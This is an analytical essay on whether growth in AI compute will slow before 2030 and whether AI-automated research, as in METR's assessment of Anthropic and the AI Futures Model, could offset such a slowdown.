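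The argument is probably right about the direction but too pessimistic about the dates, because companies have committed more money before seeing any returns than it assumed. Committing so early is also risky, because if the returns disappoint, companies will already have several years of orders on the way and may cut new orders sharply.

### The case for rapid growth until 2030

In the optimistic case, revenue grows fast enough to pay for more compute without new money from investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion. If that rate doubles every year, which would be slower growth than in any year since 2023, it will reach $1.7 trillion by late 2030. If the two companies then spent 58% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did last quarter, they would spend about $1 trillion a year, 11 times the roughly $90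 billion they spend now. Their compute spending would have grown about 1.8-fold a year, and their compute about 2.6-fold.

If revenue tripled in the first year and doubled in each of the next three, the companies could afford to increase compute about 2.8-fold a year until 2030. Share sales and loans could lift growth above that rate in the early years. Orders already placed support growth of about 3.5-fold a year through 2027.

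Revenue does not rule out fourfold growth either. By 2030 the two companies would have to spend about $6 trillion a year on compute, roughly half of what American employers pay in wages. An AI system that could do most office work might earn that much. The companies' revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, slightly less than it has so far. Electricity is a bigger obstacle, because no known plan would supply several hundred gigawatts to two companies within four years. The fastest realistic growth is therefore about 3.5-fold a year through 2027 and 2.5- to 3-fold a year from 2028 to 2030.

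### The case for a slowdown before then

The pessimistic case starts from the cloud companies' budgets. New chips add to the old ones, so total compute keeps growing even when spending doesn't. The table gives estimates of how fast the total compute of the four largest builders would grow under three assumptions about their spending after 2027. The estimates use capital spending of $250 billion in 2024, about $400 billion in 2025, $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. They also assume that a constant share goes to compute, that operations per dollar improve 1.4-fold a year and that no chips wear out.

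| Capital spending after 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.4-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Stays at $1 trillion | 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Halves in 2028 and stays there | 2.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |

The estimate for 2026 is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured, which is some reason to trust the method. In every row, growth slows in 2027, even though spending rises to $1 trillion, and does not recover. Even the top row requires the four companies to spend $2.7 trillion in 2030.

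Compute growth could follow the middle row without a crash. The companies' free cash flow is nearly gone, interest rates are higher than they were in the summer, and shareholders have begun to sell. Boards might decide that $1 trillion a year is enough until the returns are clearer. OpenAI might have to scale back at the same time for lack of funding, and delayed permits could reduce the American capacity due in 2028. In this scenario, the leading developers' compute grows 2.5- to 3.5-fold in 2027, about twofold in 2028 as they take a larger share of the total, and little more than 1.5-fold in 2030.

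The scenario in the bottom row would happen only if confidence collapsed. Existing contracts make that less likely before 2028, since Google can't easily cancel $924 billion of purchase commitments. Some other contracts are easier to end. SpaceX rents servers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

On present evidence, growth will most likely be around twofold a year from 2028. OpenAI's power target implies that rate, and the cloud companies would also reach it if they kept raising their spending as fast as Fitzgerald expects for 2027. Growth would stay near threefold only if AI revenue kept at least doubling every year and utilities connected new power much faster than they do now.

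## Whether AI-automated research can offset a compute slowdown

The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out AI research labour, so in their model slower compute growth always means slower growth in time horizons. If AI systems do more and more of the research, algorithms might keep improving quickly even if compute grows more slowly. By late 2026, AI help had probably sped up progress at Anthropic enough to make up for a substantial compute slowdown, at least for a while. The effect will last only if AI help grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

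### The condition for acceleration

Let *L* be research labour, human and AI together, and let *α* be labour's share of research effort, with the rest going to experiment compute *E*. The ideas-production equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,A^{1-\beta}\left(L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

As before, *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress, *λ* measures the returns to research effort, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When *α* is zero, this is the equation Whitfill and colleagues use.

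Now suppose that AI systems do all the research labour and that compute is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Dividing by *A* and collecting the constants into *c* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with *A* if *αλ* is greater than *β*. Progress then accelerates even without new chips, which is called a software-only singularity. The equation has the same form as the one for superexponential horizons, with *αλ* − *β* in place of *ε*. For example, if *αλ* exceeds *β* by 0.152, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 10% less time than the last. If *αλ* is less than *β*, each doubling takes longer than the last.

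Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI fall well short of the condition, which requires the product of *λ*/*β* and labour's weight in research to exceed one. Ho and Whitfill put *λ*/*β* at about 0.95 and give compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, so the product is about 0.32. With *λ* equal to one, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute would take about 65% longer than the one before. Even if experiments needed no compute and labour had the full weight, the product would be about 0.95, slightly below one.

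These figures come from rough growth rates at a single company. The assumption that AI labour grows in step with *A* may be too cautious, because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper. If effective AI labour grew with the square of *A*, labour's share would count double in the condition. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson and Houlden raised their estimates of a software intelligence explosion for this reason.

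Automation can also help without reaching the threshold, as long as compute keeps growing. If AI labour grows with both compute and algorithmic efficiency, algorithmic progress settles at

$$\frac{d\ln A}{dt} = \frac{\lambda/\beta}{1-\alpha\lambda/\beta}\cdot\frac{d\ln R}{dt}$$

where *R* is research compute. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast as under the proportional rule. But the pace is still proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would eventually halve it.

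### Why a one-off speed-up fades

Suppose AI tools double a company's research effort and then stop getting better. The pace of software progress doubles at first, but the company then uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, while its effort grows only at the old rate. If *λ* and *β* are both one and algorithms normally become 3.5 times as efficient each year, software progress slows to 1.17 times its old pace after one year and 1.04 times after two. The company's algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been, a gain of between six and seven months of normal progress.

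The speedup fades more slowly if ideas don't get harder to find as quickly. With a *β* of 0.3 and the same normal pace, software progress would still be 1.5 times as fast as normal after a year.

The forecast behind *AI 2027* assumed that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate. The forecasters noticed this assumption only when they built a replacement model. Correcting it, together with lowering their estimates of how much early AI systems help, pushed their predicted date for full coding automation about two years later.

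The AI boost to labour has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace of software progress, because human staff and compute still grow only at their old rates. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in the example, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour. Holding that pace for a year would require the AI boost to grow another twelvefold, to nearly 50 times.

### Scarce experiment compute

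The formula above lets labour replace compute without limit. With equal weights, ten times as much labour gives 3.2 times as much research effort, and a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much effort. A laboratory with thousands of untested ideas and no free chips would probably gain much less from extra labour.

If labour and compute are poor substitutes, extra labour soon stops helping. One standard formula for this case is

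$$\text{research effort} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{L}+\dfrac{0.5}{E}}$$

If *L* and *E* both start at one, ten times as much labour raises research effort only 1.8-fold, and infinite labour only doubles it. At fixed compute, no number of AI researchers could keep the feedback loop going, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could never exceed twice its starting level. The two specifications in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* give conflicting results on whether research works this way, so past data do not settle the question.

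AI systems could get around the limit by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which also includes setting research directions and learning from results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when the number of experiments is fixed. The project therefore expects any software-only singularity to come mainly from taste, and expects faster coding to matter less as compute runs short.

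In the median case of the forecasters' December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone are not enough, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter. The estimate depends on how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one, how quickly AI taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters had to infer how quickly taste improves from how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures, which is a weak basis for such an important parameter. Lifland also thinks that a company with abundant AI labour would move towards research that needs less compute, a shift the model ignores.

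### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens, and it did not test the unreleased models itself.

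The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the benchmark tasks are assumed to be, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

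When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Based on these scores and evidence they could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

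One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. AI could plausibly speed up research this way even without good judgment about which experiments are worth running. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though staff saw early signs of such contributions.

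Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in effective research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in training compute has not sped up. She widens this range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. Giving labour and experiment compute equal weight, she squares the range to get four to nine times as much effective labour. She guesses that the figure is now about ten, because ideas have become harder to find during the months of faster progress.

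In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji on Slack. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. By his calculation, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. The direct evidence on individual researchers is therefore consistent with anything from a little over twofold to more than tenfold.

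If METR is right about the overall pace, experiment compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as it is in the formula where infinite labour only doubles research effort. Under that formula, if returns to effort are proportional, more labour could never make software progress 2.5 times as fast. Either labour replaces compute fairly well, or AI is already helping researchers get more out of each experiment.

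Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on, reasoning that the details could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for a compute slowdown, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

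In August, Anthropic had publicly given a more cautious account, saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

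### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist (2024) argued in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may simply have had its reinforcement-learning boom later than OpenAI. On the public ECI, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor about a year later. Each company has had one speedup, so the industry's leading edge has not sped up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

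This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It also fits METR's November update, in which time horizons doubled no faster than in 2024 and 2025. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can scale up reinforcement learning very quickly without adding much to its total training compute.

However, Anthropic released a model with long reasoning in February 2025, eight months before its scores began to rise faster. METR also saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and for the training compute in each area, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its reasons may be good, but they are redacted. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the start of the speed-up, for which METR itself suspects causes other than AI, better than it fits the pace a year later.

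Part of the change could be a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz thinks this is defensible based on the public models alone, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay found that even with a jump, the slope afterwards is steeper. He suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. He also points to hiring, as did two of the 11 researchers METR quoted, one of whom thought it was the biggest factor.

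The evidence from OpenAI has a similar alternative explanation. In early 2026, its models' prediction of held-out code began to improve about seven times as fast as before. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI's recovery from two years of failing to scale up pre-training. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the faster improvement came from a backlog of ideas and compute, and it should slow once that backlog is used up.

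These objections make the 80% attribution doubtful, but they don't make it likely that AI had no effect. Anthropic estimated its speed-up at close to 2 before METR published, and its researchers describe experiments they would not have run without AI. A true AI speed-up of 1.3 would fit most of the public evidence about as well as 1.7.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed public attempt to combine a compute slowdown, research automation and superexponential horizons. It projects a leading company's compute and human workforce year by year, with growth rates that fall as chips, money and recruits become scarce. At each step, AI systems speed up coding and improve the choice of experiments. These gains and the compute available for experiments determine how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which determines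 how capable the next AI systems are.

The forecasters originally used time horizons to set the requirement for an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They guessed what 80% horizon it would need, then extrapolated METR's trend to find how much effective compute that horizon requires. Slower compute growth delays the automated coder whether the trend is exponential or superexponential in effective compute.

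In the December 2025 model, the shape of the horizon curve affected the forecast more than the compute slowdown did. Its forecast for full coding automation was about five years later than the AI 2027 model's with Lifland's median parameters. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and including experiment compute as an input accounted for about one more. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one, his forecast moved from 2029 to 2034. With an exponential curve that doubled every four months, it was 2030.

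The forecasters then moved their dates much earlier. The dates in the table are medians, which each forecaster adjusted for factors outside the model. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made in | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder (Lifland) | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) |
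|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | 2031 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 2027 |

Task horizons drove the change in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted METR's January task suite. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

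By August the group wanted to depend less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can change the forecast enormously. In December, Kokotajlo had warned that longer tasks are so expensive to build and time that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when a bend in the trend would matter most.

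The forecasters added two other ways to set the threshold for an automated coder, company revenue and coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a five-month doubling time for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach the threshold in May 2028.

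Coding uplift is easier to interpret than a horizon of several years, but it is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an April survey. This disagreement has a fairly small effect on the predicted date of an automated coder. If the uplift in August was 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation puts that date about a year later. A longer doubling time would have a larger effect on the date.

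Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then took METR's assessment to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what one gets by attributing 80% of a twofold speed-up to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't use time horizons directly, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

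The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because most of them depend on what Anthropic and its staff reported about the same few months. Keeping only the simulations that fit METR's central estimate also selects the model's most extreme parameters, and those are the wrong simulations to keep if the true AI speed-up is 1.3. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

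### How large a slowdown AI could offset

A simple calculation shows how much AI help might matter. It assumes that time horizons would double three times a year without AI help, with compute and software each contributing half of the growth. It also assumes that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, entirely through software. That raises the total to 5.1 doublings a year. Compute still contributes 1.5, so software must contribute 3.6, which is 2.4 times as much as before.

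If compute growth halves, compute contributes 0.75 doublings a year. Software progress might continue unchanged, or it might also halve because researchers can run fewer experiments.

| | From compute | From software | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, no AI help | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| No slowdown, AI help | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 months |
| Slowdown, AI help, software unaffected | 0.75 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 months |
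| Slowdown, AI help, software halves | 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.7 months |
| Slowdown, no AI help, software unaffected | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 months |
| Slowdown, no AI help, software halves | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 8.0 months |

With AI help, horizons double 2.6 to 4.4 times a year after the slowdown. In the worse case, this is slightly slower than the original three doublings a year, but much faster than the 1.5 without AI help.

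Keeping the total at exactly three doublings requires 2.25 from software. If the slowdown does not affect software progress, an overall AI speed-up of 1.25 is enough. METR's lower figure of 1.3 almost reaches that when 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If software progress also halves, the required speed-up is 2, more than the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer.

The result is less favourable if the starting pace of three doublings a year already includes AI help. METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, or 3.3 doublings a year, comes partly from models that Anthropic and OpenAI built with AI assistance. If three doublings a year already reflects a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, the unaided pace is about 1.8. After the compute slowdown, horizons would double 1.5 to 2.6 times a year, and their doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to between 4.7 and 8 months. AI would then offset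 the slowdown only if it sped up research further. The actual result probably lies between this case and one in which the starting pace includes no AI help, because METR's trend also includes models built before AI helped much.

The table also describes a single moment. Suppose AI help stays at its current level while growth in compute and all research inputs halves. With *λ* and *β* equal to one and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year before AI help, the total starts at 4.4 doublings a year, drops to about 2.1 after one year and 1.7 after two, and settles at 1.5. A one-time boost from AI would therefore offset a compute slowdown for only about three months before horizon growth fell below its original pace.

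If AI took over all research labour, the boost would last, but it might still be too small to offset the slowdown. With Ho and Whitfill's figures, horizons would eventually double about 1.8 times a year after the slowdown. Returning to three doublings a year would require *αλ*/*β* to be at least two-thirds, which is about twice what their figures imply but below the threshold for a software-only singularity. Above that threshold, software progress would keep accelerating whatever happened to compute, until the algorithms neared their limits.

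AI systems that do research also need compute. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, AI use by the company's 90th-percentile researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even assuming that the true cost to OpenAI is about a tenth of that, he thinks it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. More efficient models would allow more work on the same budget, but if compute grew more slowly, the company would have less of it to divide between AI researchers, the experiments they design and the training runs that use the results.
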